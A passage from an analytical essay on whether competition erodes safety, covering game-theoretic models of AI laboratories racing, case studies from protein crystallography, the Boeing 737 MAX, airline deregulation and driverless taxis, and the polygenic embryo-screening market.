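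The table also supports the claim that more firms mean more risk, though it is based on the assumption that adding laboratories adds danger only if they speed up. If each new laboratory instead brings its own danger, individual laboratories may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five laboratories.

If one laboratory alone slows to the level that a common rule would set, its two rivals reduce their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn are more optimistic and find that rivals should slow down when a firm credibly commits to safety. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by speeding up if the prize is small compared with what each laboratory stands to keep anyway.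 The White House Accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 does not limit how fast anyone moves, so in this model the race stays as fast as before.

Complete openness would work as well as the common rule. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would not race for the prize. Each laboratory's research would also advance all the others, so each would have to consider the whole danger it was adding and would choose to slow down. In practice, though, laboratories would publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

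Openness slows the race by removing the reward for being first, which Schumpeter thought firms needed in order to invent at all. Gan's laboratories already have their computing power, so they don't have to persuade investors to pay for it. In a real industry, complete openness might slow dangerous research partly by making all research harder to fund.

### What the equations leave out

All these results come from equations, and none of the papers tests its predictions against what companies have done. The most important omission is probably the public. Gan's common rule maximises the laboratories' payoff and gives no weight to patients who would have to wait four more years for a cure or to people outside the industry who would die in a catastrophe, so the best pace for society could be faster or slower than 69 months.

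The case for slowing down also depends on safety research continuing in the meantime. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that this research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. But if researchers can learn how to control a powerful model only by studying one, slower development would also slow safety research. Gan finds that if safety knowledge didn't grow at all, even the common rule wouldn't slow the laboratories down, because a longer takeoff would only expose them to danger for longer.

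The models also assume that everyone agrees on the size of the danger, but AI developers don't. Suppose one firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model believed the hazard was 1 percent a year and its equally advanced rival believed it was 4 percent. The first would race even if it trusted its rival completely. The second would want to pace, but it couldn't reduce the danger by slowing down alone, so it would probably race too.

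## Have races lowered quality or safety in other fields?

The theory of racing is hard to test on companies, because nobody can see how good a rushed product would have been with another year's work. It is easier to test on biologists who map the shapes of proteins, because they compete to publish first and a public database records the quality of their work.

### Racing to map a protein

To find a protein's structure, a scientist usually grows a crystal of it, fires X-rays at the crystal and builds a three-dimensional model that fits the resulting pattern. Journals require her to upload the model to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, before they publish her paper. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 of these models, each the first for its protein. They combined three measures of quality that don't depend on anyone's opinion:

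- the size of the smallest detail that the X-ray data reveal;
- how well the model fits the tenth or so of the data that the scientist set aside while building it;
- how often the model bends the protein's chain at unrealistic angles.

Hill and Stein also needed to know which proteins were most worth racing for. They predicted each paper's citations from what scientists knew before they started, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. Actual citations would have been a poor measure, because a better model of a protein might earn more of them. The predictions are rough, accounting for about 18 percent of the variation in citations, but they hardly depend on how well a particular scientist did the work.

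They then compared important proteins (the 90th percentile of this ranking) with unimportant ones (the 10th). The important proteins were about 60 percent more likely to be in a race, meaning that a second team had uploaded the same structure before the first team's became public. Scientists finished the important structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, the typical important structure was worse than about three-quarters of the unimportant ones.

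Allowing for the size of the molecule, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the gap in quality by only a tenth, so the gap probably doesn't exist mainly because important proteins are harder to map. Individual scientists also did worse work on their more important proteins, so the gap isn't just a result of careless scientists choosing the famous ones.

The most convincing evidence comes from structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that map a wide range of proteins. They publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures and care less about being first. If quality fell only because important proteins are harder to map, it should have fallen as much for these groups as for other scientists. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles of importance, it fell by about 0.26 standard deviations for these groups and 0.65 for other scientists. Hill and Stein attribute the difference,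 about 0.4, to competition. That estimate could be too low if the public groups also race a little, or too high if they chose easier proteins among the important ones.

In a survey, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Those told a rival was probably doing the same work expected to finish in 11 months, while those told they were probably alone expected to take 17. The group with a likely rival also planned slightly fewer checks. Over 8,000 researchers, most of them in other sciences, gave broadly similar answers. People may not do what they say they would, but Hill and Stein assigned the two scenarios at random, so the difficulty of the project can't explain the difference.

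### What the rushing cost

Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and they usually had to start again with a new crystal. Suppose a careful job takes a year and a rushed one takes six months. If a second team then spends a year redoing the rushed job properly, the result has taken eighteen months of work instead of twelve.

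Hill and Stein estimate that this duplication has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The low figure is for 18,963 repeated structures at $80,000 each, and the high one is for 54,816 at $160,000 each. But the high figure includes more than 30,000 repeats that didn't improve quality, and scientists have other reasons to map a protein again, such as seeing how a drug attaches to it. A better guess is probably about $2.5 billion, which counts only the 20,420 repeats that brought some improvement, at Hill and Stein's preferred cost of $120,000 each.

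None of these figures includes the benefit of getting the first structure a few months early, or the harm to drug research from waiting years for a good one. By one common standard, about 35 percent of the structures from scientists outside the public groups were too coarse for designing drugs. Hill and Stein don't claim that science has too much competition overall, because competition may also make people work harder and share results sooner.

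Scientists may also race harder than the rewards justify. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, compared what 822 structural biologists expected with what happened to teams that lost a race:

| | Scientists expected | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being beaten between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing after being beaten | 67% | 85% |
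| Citations lost, compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

If the losing paper gets 21 percent fewer citations, the winner gets 56 percent of the two papers' combined citations, compared with the 71 percent implied by the scientists' guess. In the earlier example of two AI companies, a difference of that size decided whether both tested their products or both released them immediately. The example used invented numbers, but it shows how an exaggerated fear of losing can start a race that the real prize would not. However, beaten scientists also received 20 percent fewer citations to their later work.

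Structural biologists once had an informal way to avoid such races. When someone announced that she had crystals of a protein, others usually left her to solve its structure. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarce. Some journals now promise to treat a paper the same way even if a rival has published the result first, which reduces the reward for coming first without requiring rivals to trust one another.

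### The Boeing 737 MAX

A poor protein model wastes money and time but rarely causes deaths. We might expect companies to be more careful when a mistake could destroy an aircraft and ruin their reputation.

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with engines that burned less fuel. Boeing responded the following August with the 737 MAX, which put larger engines on a design that regulators had first certified in 1967. The engines made the plane less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on two nearly new planes, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The pilots couldn't regain control, and 346 people died.

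*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, lists "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the Airbus A320neo among the main causes. According to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, Congressman Rick Larsen said that senior managers had put countdown clocks in conference rooms. AirlineRatings' *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* objects that the staff based their finding about competition partly on a newspaper article. The criticism is fair, but Boeing's own records provide better evidence.

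Airlines wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to switch to the MAX with little extra training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required simulator training. In an internal email from 2013, Boeing employees discussed describing MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid closer scrutiny by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the extra training that airlines wanted to avoid.

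They don't prove that the planes would have been safe if Boeing had faced no rival, since a monopolist could also have charged more for a plane that needed less training. Airbus was in the same race, and its A320neo had no comparable crashes in its first years of service, although Airbus had the advantage of starting first.

Boeing also made serious engineering errors. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake, but one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing didn't tell the FAA or its customers about that test, and most pilots didn't know that MCAS existed.

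The FAA might have caught these errors, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. In 2016 one of them raised concerns inside Boeing about false sensor readings and repeated activation of MCAS, but nobody passed these concerns on to the FAA. The committee's staff blamed regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they were meant to restrain. Competition probably gave Boeing a stronger reason to cut corners, but the weak oversight that allowed it to do so was at least as important.

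### American airlines after 1978

Competition affected airlines very differently. Until 1978 a federal board controlled which routes American airlines could fly and what they could charge. Congress then phased out those controls but kept the safety rules. Fares fell, and the number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985. Critics expected airlines to cut spending on maintenance and training so much that planes would crash.

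The economist Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, found that passenger deaths per mile continued to fall after the US deregulated its airlines in 1978, roughly in line with the trend since 1960. But accidents per departure levelled off around 1980 and ended up well above their earlier trend. The two measures differ partly because flights got longer. Most of the danger is in takeoff and landing, so a longer flight spreads much the same risk over more miles.

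Savage doubts that competition stopped the fall in accidents per departure, because the large improvements of the 1960s and 1970s came from jets and better air traffic control, and no comparable advance followed. *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose 1987) also found no decline in safety after deregulation, and weak evidence that accident rates were lower than the earlier trend predicted. Over the long run, fatal accidents involving American airlines fell from 46 in the 1970s to 30 in the 1990s and nine in a more recent ten-year period, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Safety Soars to New Heights*.

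Deregulation still cost some lives. Savage estimates that it caused 9 to 12 additional deaths a year, in three ways:

- small commuter planes replaced safer jets on some routes (5.2 to 8 deaths);
- airlines in financial trouble had more accidents (2.5 deaths);
- new airlines had accident and incident rates about 50 percent higher than established ones (1.3 deaths).

The estimate for airlines in trouble fits Shavell's argument that a firm with little left to lose has less reason to be careful. In a 1986 survey by a pilots' union, half the pilots thought their planes had too many parts with overdue maintenance. The union wasn't neutral, but pilots at airlines that had lost money were more likely to say that deregulation had harmed safety.

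Savage weighs those deaths against the 200 to 300 road deaths a year that deregulation may have prevented by getting people to fly instead of drive. In the late 1980s, a mile by car was about 47 times as deadly as a mile by air. The number of people who switched is uncertain because it comes from a statistical model of travel. But even if deregulation prevented only 20 road deaths a year, a tenth of the lower estimate, that would still exceed the additional deaths in the air.

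### Cruise and Waymo

A more recent test is the competition between two driverless taxi companies in San Francisco. In August 2023 California allowed both Cruise, which General Motors controlled, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. State officials suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors, which had spent more than $10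 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expansion.

The case for blaming competition is much weaker for Cruise than for Boeing. Cruise had been expanding quickly into new cities, and its managers had reason to worry about falling behind Waymo, but there is no good evidence that it skipped a particular test for that reason. A more cautious company might have had the same software fault, and a human driver caused the first collision. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate its dealings with officials blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

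Waymo faced the same rival and has a much better record. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. The company calculated that, compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities, its cars had about 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury and about 80 percent fewer causing any injury. One possible reason for the difference is that Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, had a parent company that could wait far longer than the ten years a venture fund usually allows.

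Waymo's employees produced these comparisons, and their method has weaknesses. Many minor crashes are never reported to the police, so the researchers had to estimate how many such crashes human drivers have. They also compared Waymo's cars with the average human driver, and that average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A sober driver in a new car with automatic braking would be harder to beat. These weaknesses could reduce the advantage, but they probably can't account for a gap of 80 or 90 percent.

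The comparison is even weaker for deaths. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that driverless fleets haven't covered enough miles to show that they kill fewer people. About 1.26 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, so average human drivers would have had only about 1.6 deaths in 127 million miles. A company would need roughly 240 million miles without a death to be 95 percent confident of beating that average.

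Crash statistics can also miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses. Cruise reported 54 percent fewer collisions than human drivers over its first million driverless miles, a few months before it lost its permits.

### Which conditions made the difference?

Visible failures don't seem to be enough by themselves to protect quality or safety. Scientists rushed their work on protein models even though anyone could look up the models' quality, because the credit went to whoever was first. Plane crashes are highly visible, but in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, Moses and Savage cite research finding that airlines' stock market value fell by an average of only $4.5 million after an accident, which is very little for an accident that may kill a hundred people. Crashes probably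 improved safety more by showing investigators what to fix than by making airlines afraid of losing customers.

An independent safety authority looks more important. California could stop Cruise within weeks because the company needed a permit, whereas the FAA had let Boeing do much of its own checking. But airline accident rates didn't rise when FAA oversight weakened. The number of inspectors per airline fell from 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985, and the agency admitted that it had mostly neglected routine inspections. Savage thinks the country may have been lucky, though existing rules and the airlines' well-tested jets may also have protected passengers.

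The reward for being first is the explanation that best fits these cases. After 1978, airlines competed mainly on fares and routes, using planes that other companies had designed and regulators had certified. An airline could gain customers by cutting fares, but it had little to gain from flying a plane before it was ready. The biologists, by contrast, could lose credit for years of work to a rival who published a month earlier. Boeing could lose an airline's business for decades, because airlines that have trained their pilots and mechanics on one family of planes seldom switch.

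Four cases are too few to separate these conditions cleanly, and driverless taxis fit least well, since the slower company survived. But the conditions probably matter in combination. A large reward for being first gives a company a reason to hide bad news as well as to hurry, so the larger the reward, the more an authority needs the power to see the company's own tests. The FAA lacked that power in Boeing's case, because no rule required the company to report that its test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

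## What has happened in the market for genetic and embryo testing?

The market for genetic testing offers the most direct test of the bio-libertarian argument, because firms sell to willing adults who want to know about their own bodies or choose among their own embryos. In 2007 companies began selling Americans tests that check points across the whole genome, while earlier consumer tests had covered only small parts of it. Since 2019 a few companies have ranked embryos by their risk of disease. Some now also rank them by expected height and intelligence, which comes close to Nozick's genetic supermarket.

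### 23andMe

Anne Wojcicki, Linda Avey and Paul Cusenza founded 23andMe in 2006, with early money from Google. Customers mailed in a tube of saliva and received reports on their ancestry and risk of various diseases. The company promoted the kits at celebrity "spit parties" and argued that people shouldn't need a doctor's permission to learn about their own genes. It cut the price from $999 in 2007 to $99 in 2012, much as Bailey would have predicted.

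Like many Silicon Valley companies, 23andMe sold its product first and dealt with regulators later. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regarded its health reports as a medical device that needed authorisation, and in November 2013 ordered the company to stop selling them. Officials complained that they had heard nothing from 23andMe since May, although it had since started a new advertising campaign. They worried that a wrong result might lead a woman to have her breasts removed unnecessarily or to skip check-ups she needed.

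Robert Green and Nita Farahany argued in Nature in 2014 that the FDA was being too cautious, because studies of customers had found little sign of distress or rash medical decisions. But the FDA's order led 23andMe to produce evidence. The FDA authorised a test for carriers of a rare disorder in 2015, reports on ten diseases in 2017 and a breast cancer test in 2018. The breast cancer test looked for only three of more than 1,000 known harmful variants, so the company had to warn customers that a negative result didn't rule out an increased risk.

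Most customers needed the test only once, and 23andMe never found another product that made enough money. The company's value peaked at about $6 billion in 2021, soon after it listed on the stock market. In 2023 attackers got into about 14,000 accounts with passwords stolen from other websites. Because customers could view the profiles of their genetic relatives, the attackers obtained information about 6.9 million people.

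The company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and the genetic data of about 15 million customers became one of the main assets for sale. More than two dozen states sued to stop a sale without customers' consent, and about 1.9 million people asked the company to delete their data. A non-profit run by Wojcicki outbid the drug company Regeneron, paying $305 million, and promised to keep the existing privacy policy. This was a fairly good result for customers, but it depended on who was willing to bid. Customers' relatives, who share much of their DNA and may never have bought a test, had no say in the sale.

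### How a company ranks embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. A couple may have as many as ten embryos to choose from. Clinics have long tested embryos for extra chromosomes and for diseases caused by a single gene. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) gives the example of sickle cell anaemia, which results from a specific mutation in one gene.

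Most common diseases depend on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. Researchers compare the DNA of people with and without a disease and weight each variant by how strongly it is associated with the disease. A polygenic score is the sum of the weights of the variants that a person or embryo carries. *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening*, from Herasight, a company in this market, describes scores that use about 7.3 million variants. Its diabetes score draws on data from about 250,000 patients and 1.5 million other people. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA, and the parents use the scores to choose among the embryos.

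The gain from choosing is limited because the embryos are siblings. Suppose a score explains 10 percent of the variation in IQ:

- IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so its variance is 225. The score accounts for 22.5 of that.
- Siblings vary only about half as much as unrelated people in their scores, which leaves 11.25. The standard deviation of the predictions among one couple's embryos is therefore about 3.4 points.
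- The highest of five random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the middle. The best-scoring of five embryos should therefore beat a randomly chosen one by 3.9 points.

| Embryos to choose from | Gain if the score explains 10% | Gain if it explains 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 3.9 points | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 5.2 points | 7.3 points |
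| 20 | 6.3 points | 8.9 points |

Doubling the number of embryos from five to ten adds only 1.3 points in the first column, and a score has to explain four times as much of the variance in IQ to double the gain. An individual child's IQ also remains hard to predict. If siblings' IQs differ as much as they usually do, the child from the top-scoring embryo would have a higher IQ than a randomly chosen sibling from the same batch about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the embryo were picked at random.

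These figures also assume that the score works as well within a family as in the wider population. It may not, because a variant with no effect on health can be common among well-off families who are healthy for other reasons. The score would then count the variant as protective, which doesn't help in choosing between two embryos with the same parents. Companies can check for this by testing whether their scores predict differences between adult siblings.

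For diseases, the benefit of screening depends largely on how parents use the scores. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* that rejecting only embryos at very high risk achieves little, whereas choosing the embryo with the lowest risk can substantially reduce the risk of a single disease. But even a large relative reduction can be small in absolute terms. About 1 person in 100 develops schizophrenia, so halving that risk prevents one case for every 200 children. Fletcher, Wu and Lu (2021) concluded in *What's the use?*, a commentary on that paper, that such screening has few benefits.

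Parents who want to avoid several diseases also have to compromise, since the embryo with the lowest risk of one may not have the lowest risk of another. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a couple might cut their child's risk of breast cancer by up to 46 percent if they selected for that alone, but by about 10 percent if they selected for overall health.

### Orchid, Nucleus and Herasight

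Scott Alexander, who supports embryo screening, compared the companies on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in July 2025. He discloses that he has used Orchid's and Herasight's products on his own embryos, and that the post began when Herasight asked him to write about its research. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* described the companies' products in May 2026.

| | Orchid | Nucleus | Herasight |
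|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts | Disease risks only | Disease risks, height, weight for height, IQ, eye and hair colour, baldness, acne, left-handedness | Disease risks, height, weight for height, longevity, IQ |
| Price in 2025 | $2,500 per embryo | $9,249 | $53,250 |
| IQ claim in 2025 | None | About 1 point | About 6 points from five embryos, up to 9 from twenty |
| Published tests within families, July 2025 | About half of its diseases | None | 17 diseases, of which 16 held up |

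Herasight's IQ claim is possible in principle. It is close to the figures in the right-hand column of the earlier table, so it requires a score that explains about a fifth of the variation in IQ. But the 17 published tests were for diseases, and in July 2025 Herasight had not yet published similar results for its trait scores.

Nucleus's claims have grown. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reported that the company's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If this is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, the expected gain over choosing at random is about half that, or 7 points. Even a 7-point gain would require a score that explains about 19 percent of the variation in IQ, while a gain of 1 point from five embryos requires less than 1 percent. Nucleus may have built a far better score since 2025,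 but customers can't tell whether it has from the projected difference.

### A product that parents can't check

An embryo score is a credence good, meaning buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Doctors diagnose type 2 diabetes at 45 on average, so parents who choose an embryo today may not learn until the 2070s whether their child gets it. Even then, they won't know what would have happened with another embryo.

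Only a study of many families could show whether the product worked. If screening cut the lifetime risk of diabetes from 30 to 22 percent, researchers would need to follow roughly 450 screened people and 450 similar unscreened ones into old age to detect the difference reliably. NPR reported in 2026 that the companies had screened embryos for hundreds of prospective parents in total. A company whose scores predict disease poorly could therefore sell them for decades before data on its customers' children provided good evidence of the problem.

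Companies can test their scores on adults much sooner, which is why the sibling tests matter so much. But most parents can't judge the statistics, so they have to rely on someone else.

### Fertility clinics are easier to judge

Competition seems to have worked fairly well in IVF itself, where patients find out within a year whether they have a baby and a 1992 law requires American clinics to report their success rates.

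Hamilton and McManus (2005), in *Technology Diffusion and Market Structure*, studied how American clinics took up ICSI, a technique for injecting a single sperm into an egg. ICSI was more likely to be available in areas with competing clinics than in areas with only one. Early adopters grew significantly if they had rivals but not if they were alone, so competition increased the reward for adopting. However, a lone clinic that adopted ICSI early was more likely to delay a competitor's arrival.

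Faster adoption of a technique is good for patients only if they need it. ICSI was developed for men with few or weak sperm. In 2015, Sheree Boulet and colleagues reported that its use had grown most among couples without that problem, for whom it didn't improve results. Their study didn't examine whether competition caused this growth.

Critics had also expected competition to push clinics to transfer too many embryos at once, which raises the chance of pregnancy but also of dangerous multiple births. Henne and Bundorf (2010), in *The effects of competition on assisted reproductive technology outcomes*, tested this with American data from 1995 to 2001, counting each clinic's competitors within 20 miles. Clinics with more competitors didn't transfer significantly more embryos or have more multiple births. They treated a larger share of older women, who are harder to help, so they don't seem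 to have turned such patients away to protect their success rates. But competition hadn't ended the risky practice either. The average clinic transferred about three and a half embryos per cycle, and 36 percent of births were multiple.

Profit-seeking owners don't seem to have harmed IVF results. In *Getting Down to Business*, La Forgia and Bodner found that after a chain bought a clinic, IVF cycles rose by 27.2 percent and success rates by 13.6 percent. An earlier draft, *Corporate Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), stresses that IVF patients can see information on price and quality. Buyers of embryo scores have much less information.

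### Do rivals keep each other honest?

Competitors have the expertise to judge a company's genetic scores and a reason to expose bad ones. In July 2025, for example, Herasight published detailed criticisms of three other companies.

Orchid was criticized for including people's ages when it measured how well its Alzheimer's score worked, because old people are much more likely to have Alzheimer's. Within three days, Orchid's white paper included a figure without age, a correction few regulators could have obtained so quickly. Without age, the score would rank a random patient above a random healthy person 72.4 percent of the time. Herasight then objected that Orchid had left out the comparable figure for an academic score, which was higher, at 74.5 percent.

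Genomic Prediction, which in 2021 announced the first baby born from polygenic selection, was also criticized. Its website promised parents choosing among five embryos a child with a 38 percent lower risk of diabetes, but the company had calculated this for five unrelated people. Herasight put the figure at about 27 percent for siblings, which the embryos would be. It also pointed out that Genomic Prediction's own research found no significant benefit from choosing between siblings for 11 of 20 diseases. Herasight concluded that the published data suggest these tests don't work. That goes too far because the margins of error were often wide, as Astral Codex Ten notes, so the data can't rule out a useful benefit.

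Nucleus received the harshest criticism. Herasight found that Nucleus's score for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) used 12 genetic variants, and that Nucleus implicitly claimed it explained 3 to 6 percent of the variation. The leading published score uses 2.3 million variants and explains about 1 percent. Herasight also accused Nucleus of advertising a test for spinal muscular atrophy, a serious muscle disease, that left out the gene responsible for 95 percent of cases. Much of this evidence came from Nucleus's reports on adults, and its embryo product may have differed. Nucleus replied that it had validated its models internally and would publish the results soon. That October it released nine models for outsiders to inspect, though we don't know whether the criticism prompted this.

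Alexander finds the dispute reassuring. He argues that companies that attack one another so freely couldn't conspire to stay silent, so we would probably have heard if nothing worked at all. This is a good argument that the whole industry isn't a fraud, but it is less reassuring about any particular number, because each critic is also selling something. Herasight says its scores explain 122 percent more of the variation than Orchid's on average. Because the gain from choosing among embryos grows only with the square root of the variation explained, parents would get about 49 percent more benefit. Alexander is also reassured that Alex Young, a geneticist whom people on all sides had cited as an authority, works with Herasight. But that leaves the public with one fewer independent judge.

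Competition has also pushed companies to promise more. Genomic Prediction and Orchid refused to predict traits such as IQ. In June 2025 Nucleus offered to predict them from Genomic Prediction's raw data, which customers could forward, so Genomic Prediction's refusal no longer kept its customers from choosing embryos by those traits. Herasight entered the market with its own IQ score the following month.

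Advertising made the claims cruder. According to TBPN Digest's *Nucleus Genomics subway ad blitz triggers fraud allegations and a competitor lawsuit* (2025), Nucleus put up more than 1,000 advertisements in the New York subway, some of them claiming that "IQ is 50% genetic", although it couldn't offer the service in that state. The figure is within the range suggested by twin studies, but it covers all genetic influence on IQ, and any company's score captures only part of that. Critics also accused Nucleus of using fake testimonials, an allegation that *Nucleus Genomics faces criticism as it and other firms promise embryo optimization* (2025) describes as publicly disputed. A month earlier, in *Genomics Goes Public* (2025), Nucleus had said that couples with five embryos could expect to cut the risk of common diseases such as Alzheimer's, diabetes and cancers by more than 50 percent, though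 few couples could expect that for several of these diseases at once.

### What doctors, watchdogs and courts have done

In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) concluded that polygenic embryo screening was not ready for clinical use. It said clinics should offer the screening only in supervised research, because the evidence didn't support its accuracy, safety or clinical value. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics also considers the science too immature. Neither opinion is binding, and five months after ASRM's announcement, Nucleus claimed a network of more than 160 clinics in *Southern California Reproductive Center Joins Nucleus IVF+ Network as Patient Demand Accelerates* (2026).

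The FDA has less control over these companies than it had over 23andMe. In March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down an FDA rule that would have regulated tests developed within a single laboratory as medical devices. TBPN Digest's *Nucleus Genomics launches embryo IQ and disease screening* (2025) reports that Nucleus avoids being classified as a device by not recommending which embryo to implant and by treating traits as separate from medical diagnosis. This is hard to reconcile with the company's sales pitch about having "your best baby".

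The clearest official criticism has come from the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's watchdog. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reported in September that the watchdog had found Nucleus's marketing overstated the accuracy of predictions for disease, height, IQ and eye colour. The watchdog can only recommend changes, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The projection of a 14.3-point difference was in the news two months later.

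Courts have difficulty with credence goods too. In June 2026 a federal judge in Colorado dismissed a proposed class action accusing a fertility clinic chain of deceptively marketing embryo tests. According to Law360's *Fertility Chain Beats Suit Alleging Bogus Embryo Test Claims*, none of the patients claimed that their own test had been inaccurate or had caused a miscarriage or failed pregnancy. Parents suing over a polygenic score would find inaccuracy even harder to show, because a child's diabetes diagnosis doesn't prove that a 22 percent risk estimate was wrong. Customers have also sued Genomic Prediction, in *Anderson et al v Genomic Prediction Inc et al*, but that complaint is about its chromosome tests.

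### Is the product worth buying?

Supporters can accept many of these criticisms and still think screening is worth the price for people already having IVF. Alexander calculates that Genomic Prediction's $3,250 test, if it lowers the risk of diabetes by 12 percentage points, costs about $27,000 per case prevented. Herasight's correction raises this to about $40,000. Many people with diabetes would gladly pay that to be rid of it, and the same test covers other diseases.

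His case for paying for IQ is weaker. He values one extra point at $670 a year in salary, so six points over a forty-year career would bring in $160,800, about three times Herasight's price. But the child won't start earning for two decades. If parents discount future money at 3 percent a year, those earnings are worth about $48,500 today, less than the $53,250 they would pay. Intelligence may have benefits besides income, but the calculation also assumes that Herasight's six-point figure is accurate.

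Supporters can also argue, largely correctly, that a useless score does little harm, because parents have to choose an embryo somehow and a meaningless number is no worse than a random choice. But parents who have IVF only to get the scores go through weeks of hormone treatment and minor surgery for nothing. A faulty test for a single-gene disease is more dangerous, because carriers may rely on it instead of a proper one.

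Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told NPR that parents who select for blue eyes might unknowingly also select for a disease. Alexander replies that most known genetic correlations between diseases are zero or favourable, so lowering the risk of one disease tends to lower the risk of others. Alexander's argument is more convincing than Klugman's for the diseases that researchers have studied, but they can't check correlations with diseases they haven't measured.

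The bioethicist James Tabery worries about how parents will treat a child who disappoints them after they paid for a clever one. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* criticises Nucleus for selling an illusion of control and making genetic counselling optional. More accurate scores wouldn't remove this worry, because they would still often be wrong about an individual child. Fechtel (2026) adds in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* that the companies press parents to make their children compete from the start of life.

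It is also unclear how widely the benefits will spread. Reading a genome cost about $100 million in 2000 and now costs about $100, an even steeper fall than Bailey expected for HIV drugs. But embryo screening requires IVF, which costs about $15,000 in the United States and has hardly become cheaper in 25 years. The scores also work best for people of European descent. Herasight estimates that choosing among five embryos cuts the risk of diabetes by 47 percent for a European couple with no family history of it, and by 29 percent for an African couple. Lower prices won't close that gap, which exists mainly because researchers have collected far more DNA from Europeans.

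## Can each buyer choose freely and everyone still end up worse off?

Suppose embryo scores were cheap and accurate, worked equally well for every family, and came with explanations all parents understood. Most objections to that market would disappear. But buyers could still lose if they want an advantage over other people, because not everyone can be ahead.

A positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on having more of it than others. Imagine that Ann and Ben are equally good candidates for a job worth $20,000 more to each of them than their next best option. A memory drug costs $6,000. If only one of them takes it, that person's chance of getting the job rises from 50 to 90 percent. If both take it, their chances are equal again. The table shows what each can expect to gain after paying for the drug:

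| | Ben doesn't buy | Ben buys |
|---|---|---|
| Ann doesn't buy | Ann $10,000, Ben $10,000 | Ann $2,000, Ben $12,000 |
| Ann buys | Ann $12,000, Ben $2,000 | Ann $4,000, Ben $4,000 |

Ann does better by buying the drug whether or not Ben buys it, and the same is true for Ben. So both buy it, and each ends up $6,000 worse off than if the drug had never existed. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one between the two AI companies, except that the players are buyers instead of sellers.

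The drug works, and nobody has deceived anyone. Andreessen's claim that a sale happens only if it benefits both sides is true of each sale here, taking the other candidate's choice as given. But the two sales together benefit only the seller, who receives $12,000.

The result changes if the drug is also useful in itself. If a better memory were worth $7,000 to its owner apart from the job, Ann and Ben would each be $1,000 better off than without the drug. The same would be true if each one's better work brought the other $7,000 of benefit. When both buy the drug, neither gains an advantage in competing for the job, so they are better off only if its other benefits exceed its cost.

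### The enhanced rat race

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, argues that human enhancement could produce a trap of this kind even if the enhancements had real benefits. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Enhancements will keep improving about as fast as consumer electronics, so a state-of-the-art one will look clunky within five years.
2. People won't be able to update some of the most powerful ones. Parents choose an embryo's genes only once, and a brain implant may work only if surgeons insert it in early childhood.
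3. People with newer enhancements will outcompete people with older ones for jobs, influence and status.
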